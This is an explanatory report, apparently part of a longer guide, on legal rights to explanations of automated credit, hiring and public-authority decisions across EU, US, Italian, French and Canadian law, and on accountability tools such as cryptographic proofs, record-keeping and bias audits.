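The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives lenders a more specific duty. It covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. Consumers can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give their own view, and request a review. Applicants who are refused can therefore discuss the decision with someone, which a written list of reasons does not allow.

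### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains another right to explanation, which differs from the GDPR's. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk provides the text online as *Article 86*.

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions with such effects, based on the output of a high-risk system, that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
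| Who must explain | The controller, which decides why and how to process the data | The deployer, which uses the AI system |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 covers the high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, notes that the annex includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness, unless it is used to detect fraud. If a loan officer reads a score and then refuses the loan, the decision may fall outside the GDPR's right but within Article 86. The applicant would ask the bank for the explanation, not the software's developer.

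Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, concludes in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 therefore does not apply where the GDPR's right does. BEUC wants the Commission to publish guidelines requiring explanations to help people recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. It argues that the reasoning in the Dun & Bradstreet case also applies to the AI Act, because the GDPR's right and Article 86's both exist so that people can exercise other rights. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, makes the less hopeful prediction that Article 86 will remain secondary to the GDPR.

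The phrase "main elements of the decision" could require very little. A bank might say that its system rated the applicant a high risk, that a loan officer also looked at the payslips, and that the rating was decisive. This would accurately describe the system's role but not explain the rating. On BEUC's reading, it would not be enough, because the applicant could not tell whether the rating was based on biased data or on an unlawful ground.

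### Did the 2026 amendment delay this right?

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027.

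The amendment doesn't change the text of Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, or give it a new application date, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also warns companies against assuming a blanket postponement.

A bank would still have a serious argument for refusing to answer. Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The bank could say that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can have a right that depends on that classification before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that legislators could easily have added Article 86 to the list of postponed provisions if they had wanted to delay it.

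The bank's other argument rests on the amended Article 111, which covers high-risk systems already in service before the postponed rules begin on 2 December 2027. The Act applies to operators of those systems only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date. Read literally, this would exempt private lenders from the whole Act, including Article 86, for every system in use today until they changed its design significantly. SRD Rechtsanwälte describes the exemption more narrowly, as relief from the high-risk obligations, and the amendment's recitals mostly discuss what providers must do before they can sell a system. But the article's wording covers "this Regulation", which favours the bank.

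Enforcement is also uneven. People can complain to a market surveillance authority, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the amendment, reports that several member states had not yet appointed authorities for certain AI systems. These gaps affect loan applicants less, because the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive also protect them. A job applicant rejected by a manager who has read a program's ranking may have little protection besides the AI Act.

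### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The GDPR's right could change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. The proposal would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, sees this as a move away from a general ban. Supporters in industry regard it as a useful clarification.

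EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, fears that automated decisions would become the default in credit and employment, with human intervention reduced to a formality. It also objects to a change that would affect the right to an explanation more directly, by letting companies refuse or charge for some data access requests, including on the ground that the person was not asking exclusively for data protection purposes. Refused loan applicants usually ask because they want the loan, so a bank might try to use this ground against the people the right is meant to help.

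Member states appeared to resist the change to Article 22 in their early negotiations. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that seemed to have dropped the change. Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The Council and Parliament still have to agree on a text, so for now the existing Article 22 and the court's interpretation of it apply.

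### Reasons for refusal in American credit law

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to notify the applicant, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either state their reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. This applies whether a person or a program makes the decision.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The bank that told its applicant only that the score was 540 and the minimum 600 would break American law.

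The reasons can still be very brief. According to the regulation's official commentary, they must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived there for too short a time. It also need not say what income would have been enough. The commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

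Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system can choose the reasons in more than one way. It can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of applicants who only just passed or of all applicants. Suppose the bank's score is income minus debts, and the applicant again has an income of 40 and debts of 20.

| Comparison group | Average income | Average debts | Points lost on income | Points lost on debts | Main reason |
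|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 50 | 25 | 10 | 0 | Income |
| All applicants | 45 | 10 | 5 | 10 | Debts |

The bank can therefore truthfully give either reason for the same refusal, just as SHAP can give different results for different reference applicants. The commentary was written for scorecards that award points for each fact. A neural network has no separate points for income and debts, so the bank must first choose a method for dividing the score between them, and that choice can also change the main reason.

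In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, stated that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague reason by saying that its model is too complicated to understand. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders may not pick the nearest reason from the official sample form if it does not reflect the real one. For instance, a lender whose model marked an applicant down for their profession should not write "insufficient projected income".

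The bureau's circulars interpret the law without adding to it, so withdrawing one does not change the law. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on various subjects in a single notice. Even if a circular is withdrawn, lenders cannot safely give vague reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require specific and accurate ones.

An American applicant gets this information more easily than a European one, who usually has to ask for it. But it consists of only a few deciding facts, and the Act gives the applicant no right to discuss the refusal with anybody.

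### California's rules on automated decisions

California has added duties that resemble the GDPR's. The state's privacy agency issued rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act that took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care in which the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. Human review takes a decision outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

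Before using the technology, businesses must tell people what it is for and how it works, and must often let them opt out. Anyone who asks afterwards can learn the logic the technology used to process their data, the outcome, and how the business used the output to make its decision. This explanation goes beyond the principal reasons because it covers how the system got from the person's data to its output.

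Bank customers may benefit less than this suggests, because the California Consumer Privacy Act exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what people put in a loan application. Job applicants and tenants are more likely to be able to use the new rights. Businesses may also withhold trade secrets, and the California rules, unlike the European judges, do not require them to give the secrets to a court that would weigh the applicant's interest.

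### If nobody can find the true reasons

If the bank has tested its network and still cannot say why it refused the applicant, it cannot send a lawful notice in the United States, because the notice must give the principal reasons. The bank should therefore not use the network to refuse credit. Applicants can sue for their losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 each.

The position under the GDPR is similar but less settled. A model's complexity does not excuse a bank from explaining its decision, and a supervisory authority can order the bank to explain, stop it from processing the data, or fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice of the EU did not require companies to abandon models they only partly understand. A bank could argue that a simplified description, tested and found accurate for applicants like this one,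 states the principles the bank actually applied. National courts will have to decide how accurate such a description must be.

California's rules also make no exception for complex systems, although a business might satisfy them with a fairly general description of the logic. A bank could perhaps meet its duty under Article 86 of the AI Act by describing what part the score played in the loan officer's decision, without understanding the network.

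A bank that sends a plausible but false reason may be harder to catch than one that admits it has no explanation, because none of these laws sets a standard test of whether an explanation is faithful. CK had reason to suspect a mistake because the agency had sent her a good score after she failed the credit check. An applicant who receives a false explanation that fits the refusal has no such reason, and may never ask a regulator to run the network again.

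## What happens when a public authority cannot explain its system?

In many legal systems, a public authority must generally give reasons for its decisions, because it exercises power on the public's behalf and people cannot choose a different authority. A private firm generally has to give reasons only where a particular law requires it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, includes the duty to give reasons in the right to good administration. American federal agencies must normally state briefly why they have refused an application, and courts can set aside a decision that an agency has not adequately explained.

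The Italian regional court T.A.R. Lazio, in *Sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* (2019), said that an authority's reasons let the person affected, and then a judge if that person sues, follow the logical and legal steps that led to the decision. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, add the democratic argument that people who govern themselves are entitled to answers, directly or through auditors, from officials who act in their name.

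An honest official may still be unable to give a satisfactory answer. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a public servant who ranks job candidates with software and truthfully says that this seemed the fairest method in the time she had. Because she was poorly trained, she does not know that the software is unsuitable for that post. Nobody should accept her account as a good justification.

### The Chenery rule

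American courts also care about when an agency gave its reasons. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let the managers of a utility company benefit from shares they had bought during its reorganisation. The Commission relied on earlier court rulings about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the refusal. The Commission's lawyers also defended the refusal by citing the agency's experience with reorganisations. The Court would not consider that argument, because a decision of this kind must be judged on the grounds the agency gave at the time, and the Commission had not relied on that experience when it decided.

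The agency may, however, decide again. The Commission reconsidered the case, reached the same result for new reasons, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947.

Suppose a federal agency refuses a farmer a loan because a neural network produced a low score, and mentions only the score in its letter. When the farmer sues, the agency's lawyers run SHAP, find that debts contributed most to the score, and tell the court that the farmer owed too much. Even if the calculation is right, the court should not uphold the refusal on that ground under Chenery, because no official relied on it when refusing the loan.

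The result changes if the official runs SHAP before signing the letter and gives debt as the reason. Computer scientists would still call the explanation post-hoc, since a separate method produced it after the network had produced the score. But it came before the agency's decision, so Chenery does not rule it out. The explanation could still be wrong, because debt may not have lowered the score. Courts seldom investigate whether an official's stated reason was the real one. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census as contrived, but it treated the case as exceptional. A farmer with access to the stored network could check the reason more easily than someone trying to prove what an official was thinking, because an expert could resubmit the application with smaller debts and see whether the score rises.

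The agency might reply that rerunning the network only reveals a reason it already had for the decision. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not add new ones. An agency that had written "too much debt" could probably use reruns to show how much debt was too much, but one that had written "score too low" would have very little to elaborate on.

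### Secret systems and learned systems

A public authority may be unable to explain a system because a vendor keeps it secret or because nobody understands it. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, calls the first kind of system a proprietary black box and the second a technical black box, and notes that a system can be both. The best-known disputes involve secrecy, and none of the systems below was a neural network.

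| System | How it worked | Why people could not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher scores in Houston | A statistical model of pupils' test results | The vendor kept the equations and code secret |
| COMPAS risk scores in Wisconsin | A statistical comparison of a defendant with other offenders | The vendor kept the weights secret |
| Placement of teachers in Italy | Rules that people had written into a program | The ministry had not explained the rules |
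| Visa triage in Canada | A decision tree trained on past applications | The government has published little about the facts it uses |

Chenery did not apply to the two American cases, which concerned a school district and a state court. The people affected relied instead on the constitutional right to due process, which broadly means fair treatment before the state takes away someone's liberty or property.

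### Houston's teachers

Between 2011 and 2015 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results had improved compared with the state average. A software company, SAS, calculated each teacher's score and divided it by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers whose result was below −2 were rated "well below" average. A teacher whose pupils fell 3 points short would be rated "below" if the standard error was 1.5, which gives −2.00, but "well below" if it was 1.4, which gives −2.14.

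Teachers could lose their jobs because of these ratings. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of those it rated ineffective, and it added low scores to its grounds for not renewing a contract. Nine teachers and their union sued.

SAS would not disclose its equations or code even to the district, which did not check the scores. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than a teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores. The district also refused to correct one teacher's score in isolation. To do so, it would have had to pay SAS to repeat the whole analysis, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

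The district asked for summary judgment, meaning a ruling in its favour without a trial. In May 2017 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), refused this on one claim, that the teachers had no meaningful way to challenge a dismissal based on their scores. The judge followed a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. Their urine samples had been destroyed at the laboratory, so the controllers could not have them retested, just as the teachers could not check their scores. The judge accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets but not that the district could dismiss people based on them, so the right remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

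The judge rejected the other claims, which were that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching, that the system was too vague for teachers to know what it required, and that it denied them equal protection of the law. He wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". He did not find that the scores were wrong, and his ruling on the remaining claim only allowed it to go to trial.

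The district settled before trial in October 2017, agreeing to stop using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for dismissal and to pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017). The teachers' union's *Federal Suit Settlement* (AFT) states more precisely that the district may not dismiss a teacher based on such a score as long as the teacher cannot independently test or challenge it. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

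This ruling might be less of an obstacle to neural networks than it first appears. The judge considered a score accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly by its own method from the right data. An expert with a network's weights and the teacher's data could check that without knowing the network's strategy. A district could therefore meet much of the objection by disclosing both, though its teachers might still not know why they had scored badly. They could argue that they need to know the strategy too, because the judge also cited a rule that teachers must learn the cause of a dismissal in enough detail to show any error. If the network relied on an irrelevant fact, that would arguably be an error even if the score was calculated correctly.

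### A risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. When the judge ruled out probation, he mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

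Loomis argued that he could not check the scores because the program's maker, Northpointe, would not disclose how it weighed the facts. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his criminal history. He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other evidence made the score unreliable. He still could not find out whether COMPAS had given his twelve earlier arrests too much weight.

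The court restricted the use of COMPAS, however. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison somebody or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may a score be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. A judge who considers the scores must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing them must also warn judges that:

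- Northpointe keeps the weighting secret.
- The scores identify groups at high risk, not particular individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody had yet completed a study checking the scores against Wisconsin's own population.
- Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing.

These warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they don't help the judge tell whether a particular defendant's score is too high. In a separate opinion, Justice Abrahamson wrote that the justices themselves had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had got few answers. She had objected when the court turned down Northpointe's offer to submit a brief. She would have required sentencing judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

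Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. That distinction is hard to enforce. The sentencing judge said at a later hearing that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the scores, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this. He had given his other reasons at the original sentencing, but he made this claim afterwards, and nobody could test it. He may have been wrong about what influenced him, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were when they were sure that the position of the stockings had not affected their choice.

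The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*). This left the Wisconsin ruling in place, but the Court did not decide whether the ruling was right.

### Rules that an authority must be able to explain

Italy's highest administrative court required more than a chance to check the calculation. In 2015 the education ministry had used a program to assign newly hired teachers to posts. The program sent some experienced teachers to distant provinces and to types of school where they had never worked. Teachers who ranked below them were hired a few weeks later and got posts near home.

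The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza n. 2270* (2019) encouraged authorities to automate large numbers of routine decisions that require no discretion. But it treated the program's rule as an ordinary administrative rule, made by people and only applied by the machine. The authority must therefore disclose who created the algorithm, how they developed it, how it reaches decisions, what priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. The authority must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can understand the rule and judges can decide whether it is reasonable.

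The teachers won. The court found it impossible to understand how the program had allocated the posts and held that this alone invalidated the procedure. The results also appeared irrational and seemed to conflict with a statute that required the ministry to follow the teachers' preferences. By then the ministry had moved the teachers to more suitable posts under an interim order, and the court confirmed those placements.

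In effect, the Consiglio di Stato required the ministry to disclose its strategy. The ministry could do this because somebody had written the rules down. With a neural network, an authority would have to discover the rule after training and then show that its description was accurate. The court mentioned deep learning only in passing, as a case where constant testing and updating are especially important. Later that year, in *Sentenza n. 8472* (2019), the court accepted that authorities could also use algorithms for discretionary decisions. It also held that vendors' secrecy could not limit transparency, because a company that supplies such a tool to the state accepts the consequences.

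France's constitutional court came closer to addressing machine learning in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018). A group of senators had challenged a bill that would let authorities make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The court upheld the provision because of its safeguards. The authority must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, if they ask, describe the algorithm's main features. If secrecy prevents that description, the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone. The authority must also control the system well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case. The court concluded that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

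The ruling does not ban neural networks. A network's weights usually stay fixed once training ends, so an authority that tested and approved every new version could argue that the network never revised its rules without permission. The duty to explain each case in detail is a bigger problem, because an authority could approve a network after thorough testing and still be unable to say how it had handled one person's application. The ruling also leaves an authority more freedom if an official makes the final decision, because that decision is then not based solely on the algorithm.

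### Would the purpose, data and test results be enough?

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr think American agencies can use learned models and still meet their duty to give reasons. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), they distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see what government is doing, from "reasoned transparency", which requires government to justify it. They argue that neither has ever required officials to reveal everything, and that an agency can satisfy the law by explaining a model's purpose, design and basic functioning. The agency would state the objective the model was trained to meet, describe the data, and show from tests that the model works well enough for the job.

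The farm-loan agency might tell the refused applicant: "Congress requires us to avoid loans that are unlikely to be repaid. We trained a network on our past loans to predict default, tested it on loans it had not seen, and found that it made fewer mistakes than our previous method. We have checked that your details were correct." The agency could give these reasons before or at the time of its decision, so it would not have to come up with a justification during a lawsuit. A court could ask whether predicting default serves the purpose Congress set and whether the tests were sound. American judges are also used to deferring to agencies on technical questions.

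But the agency could send the same letter to every applicant it refuses. The letter would be equally true whether the network used the gap between income and debts or income alone. Good test results would not rule out a shortcut like the copyright tag in the horse photographs, either. The farmer would know what the agency was trying to achieve and how often it succeeded, but would have nothing specific to dispute except the accuracy of the data.

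Busuioc objects to opaque models because nobody can question the logic behind their results. A judge who receives a risk score, for instance, probably cannot assess the assumptions and interactions that produced it, and may take it at face value. Busuioc does not think explanation software solves this, because it describes an approximation of the model, and argues that public bodies should instead prefer models that people can understand directly. Researchers have found that simple models using two or three facts predict reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses 137.

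Busuioc also argues that designers make political choices when they decide which errors to tolerate or which definition of fairness to apply. Under Coglianese and Lehr's approach, an agency would have to reveal many of these choices when it explained its objective and testing, but that is less help to somebody contesting a single refusal. Their argument is most convincing for decisions such as which restaurants to inspect, where an inspector has to find a dirty kitchen before anyone is penalised. If an authority uses a network to refuse a benefit, no later step supplies the missing reason. Busuioc's preference for a simpler model then seems right, at least where it is about as accurate. Where a network is much more accurate, the authority would have to weigh fewer mistakes against people's ability to challenge the ones that remain.

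### What Canada tells visa applicants

Canada's immigration department made the choice Busuioc recommends. It uses a decision tree to sort applications for temporary visas by complexity and to approve the eligibility of some straightforward applicants automatically. Government reviewers praised the tree's transparency but suggested trying more complex models, including neural networks. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

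The explanation mostly stayed inside the government. Das and colleagues examined the department's published impact assessment, in which only nine of 65 questions about risk asked for a detailed answer. The assessment describes the system as easy to interpret but gives little detail about which facts the tree uses or how it separates simple applications from complex ones. The officers who decide the remaining cases do not learn the tree's rules or its analysis of an application. This is meant to protect their independence, but it also leaves them unable to tell an applicant why the system did not approve the application automatically.

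The researchers also collected 3,227 posts from Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. About 5% were in groups of posts specifically about temporary visas. Applicants described refusal letters that gave generic grounds, such as insufficient money or weak ties to their home country, and asked one another what had actually been wrong. They compared bank balances, guessed how much nationality mattered, and advised each other to prove they owned property.

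These posts are not a representative sample and are weak evidence against the decision tree. The system cannot refuse anybody, so officers wrote the refusals people complained about. The tree can still affect applicants by leaving them to wait for an officer while others get quick approval. The department rated the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", but visa delays and refusals can disrupt people's plans. One pregnant woman wanted her parents to come and support her, but the department had already refused them visas, and she worried that another refusal would hurt their future chances.

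Another post concerned a traveller who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. He had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for his time in Canada. The officer refused the visa partly because his finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel", but did not say how much would have been enough.

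## Can a system be held to account without an explanation of its strategy?

Even if nobody can say how a network decides, a forum can still check whether its owner applied one rule to everybody, who made which choices in building it, and whether its results meet a legal standard. The owner can also avoid the problem by using a system that must work out its reasons in order to reach a decision.

### Proving that everyone got the same rule

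Suppose the refused applicant suspects that the bank has one rule for its friends and another for everybody else. The bank insists that it has a single rule but will not reveal it, because applicants might game it and competitors might copy it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains how the bank could prove its claim without revealing the rule. The bank would prove what the paper calls procedural regularity, which means that it fixed its rule in advance and applied it in every case.

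The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before it decides any applications, the bank takes the file containing its rule *R*, adds a long random number *r*, runs both through a hash function *H*, and publishes the result:

*c* = *H*(*R*, *r*)

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. In practice, nobody can work backwards from *c* to the rule, and the bank cannot find a second rule that gives the same *c*. The random number is needed because lending rules can be easy to guess. Without it, a competitor could hash "approve if the margin is at least 20", then 21, then 22, until one matched *c*.

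The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a woman proves to him that the colours differ without saying which ball is which. He puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then brings them out and asks her whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and she would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

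The bank has to prove a longer statement. If *x* is the applicant's data and *d* the decision, the statement is "I know an *R* and an *r* such that *H*(*R*, *r*) = *c* and *R*(*x*) = *d*." Software rewrites this whole calculation as a set of equations, and the proof lets the applicant's computer test them at random points that the bank could not predict. A false calculation would almost certainly fail. For a single loan, the procedure goes like this:

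1. The bank publishes *c* before it accepts applications.
2. The applicant reports an income of 40 and debts of 20. The bank runs its rule and refuses.
3. The bank sends the refusal with a proof that the rule sealed in *c* gives this result for these figures.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against *c*. Every other applicant checks against the same *c*.
5. If a court later orders the bank to disclose its rule, the bank hands over *R* and *r*. The court recomputes the hash to confirm that this was the rule all along.

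Kroll, Huey and colleagues also discuss decisions that involve chance, such as the US diversity visa lottery. In these cases, the authority must commit to its source of random numbers as well, and combine it with numbers it does not control. Otherwise it could repeat the draw until its favourites won.

With such a proof, the company that scored the Houston teachers could have shown that each score came from its secret formula and the data it held. But the proof cannot show that the data are accurate or the rule is fair. A bank that committed to refusing everyone called Smith could prove that it had done so in every case. It could also prove that it had followed strategy C, which switches from one test to another when debts reach 30, without revealing the switch to the applicant.

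In the later chapter, Kroll separates the question of whether a system follows the rules people have set for it from the question of whether those rules are the right ones. Cryptography helps answer only the first. The second is harder to answer for a trained network because nobody wrote its rule, and engineers and policymakers normally examine a rule while they are writing it.

For the purposes of a proof, a neural network is a long calculation, and the bank can seal its weights in *c* like any other rule. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion weights had produced a given output, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. An ordinary loan-scoring network is far smaller. Proving how a network was trained takes much more computation. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues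 (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights, and training takes thousands of steps. Later systems are probably faster, but a bank would still find it easier to prove which network refused the applicant than to prove that it trained a large network on the data it claims.

### Keeping records that someone can review

English judges have long reviewed officials' decisions without direct access to the officials' thoughts. As Cobbe and colleagues explain, judges generally ask whether an official followed a proper process, not whether the outcome was right, and English law imposes no general duty to give reasons. For example, an official must consider every relevant fact and no irrelevant ones. A reviewer can test much of this for a network without understanding its weights, by checking which facts the designers selected, what data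 they trained it on, and what information it received about the person affected by the decision.

Cobbe and colleagues call a decision process reviewable if its owner keeps the records needed for such a check. They divide the process into four stages, illustrated here with records a bank might keep.

| Stage | Steps | Example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, procurement | Minutes of the meeting where the board decided to predict defaults |
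| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | A list of the past loans used, and of those left out |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The applicant's data, the version of the network, the score, and what the loan officer did with it |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Complaints, test results and corrections |

They do not want organisations to record everything, since that would threaten people's privacy and could bury the important documents. The records should suit the forum that will need them. They also describe unintended secrecy, where staff never think to write down a decision because they do not expect anyone to ask about it.

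Kroll recounts a rocket accident that shows how much can depend on such decisions. Thirty-seven seconds after the first Ariane 5 took off in 1996, software on a backup system crashed while converting a number too large for the new format. The active system was running the same calculation and crashed almost immediately afterwards. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself, at a direct cost of about $370 million. The faulty routine kept the rocket balanced on the ground and had no use after take-off, but engineers had left it running in case of a short delay. The inquiry found that nobody had properly analysed that choice. It spread responsibility across several groups, including programmers, testers and managers, many of whom could have caught the problem.

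Records are good evidence of what people knew and chose, so they help a forum answer the excuse that too many people were involved to hold anyone responsible, but they are poor evidence of what a network learned by itself. If the bank's network penalises people who have recently moved house, that won't be in the minutes, because nobody at the bank decided it. A reviewer could see that the network received applicants' postcodes, but not whether it used them as a stand-in for race. With a complete log, the reviewer could rerun old decisions to find out, but would then be trying to recover the network's strategy.

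Record-keeping also changes how people work. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. Most of their organisations (87%) recorded information about these systems automatically, and 58 respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation. Fifty of them considered the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful or had started to take documentation seriously.

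However, 23 respondents said that employees had resisted record-keeping or tried to evade it. One described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then undoing the changes after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues compare this with "coffee badging", where employees who have to work in the office swipe their card at the door and soon leave. The attendance record is accurate, but it no longer shows who worked in the office.

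The survey relied on volunteers' own reports, and most of the volunteers had no more than five years' experience, so its percentages may not hold for banks or public authorities. Still, a forum should not assume that a complete file is truthful. A bank could make tampering harder by publishing a hash of each record when it creates it, as with the sealed rule, but this would not stop an employee from writing a false record.

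### The audit of pymetrics

An auditor can test a system's results against a standard without asking how the system reaches them. A well-documented example is the audit of pymetrics, a firm that screened job applicants for other companies. Applicants played twelve online games, and a model compared their play with that of the hiring company's successful employees. The firm said it checked every model for discrimination before releasing it.

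*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how researchers from Northeastern University tested that claim in the summer of 2020. The firm gave them its source code, internal documents and data from a completed project. The researchers asked five questions.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two groups by sex and five by race or ethnicity |
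| Do the models use applicants' race or sex as an input? | No, the firm used these only to test finished models |
| Could a client's faulty or biased data get a discriminatory model past the test? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Are there safeguards against careless or malicious staff? | Yes, a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist |
| Does the way the firm prepares its data undermine the test? | Its method of filling in missing values affected groups differently, but not enough to matter |

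The four-fifths rule comes from American guidelines on hiring. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally look for discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Suppose a model recommends 60 of 100 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio is 45/60 = 0.75, so the model fails. If it recommended 48 Black applicants, the ratio would be exactly 0.80 and it would pass.

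*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the full report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, concluded that the firm had passed, subject to limits set out at length. The auditors had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or of the groups, and not to test combinations such as Asian women. They did not examine whether the games measured anything relevant to the job. A rejected applicant could therefore read the whole report without learning why her way of playing a game should rule her out for an interview. The auditors describe the models as interpretable, but they had not agreed to check why the models rated one player above another.

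The firm also paid for the audit. The auditors admitted that this raised legitimate concerns about their objectivity, but argued that few people could afford to do audits if only unpaid ones counted. They took the money as a grant to the university, received all of it before delivering their findings, and published the contract and budget. They kept their tests secret from the firm and could publish bad results after giving it 30 days to fix the problems. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* has eight authors, half of whom worked for pymetrics, but it says that those four did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

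These precautions address the auditor's payment better than the scope of the audit. An honest auditor can still give a firm a clean report simply because the firm helped choose the questions.

The result of a bias audit can depend on whether it tests all jobs together or each one separately. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) analyses about 4.2 million job applications that pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the company's models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, well above the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule. But American guidelines apply that rule to each job separately. When the researchers did so, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions they could test. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants had gone to those positions.

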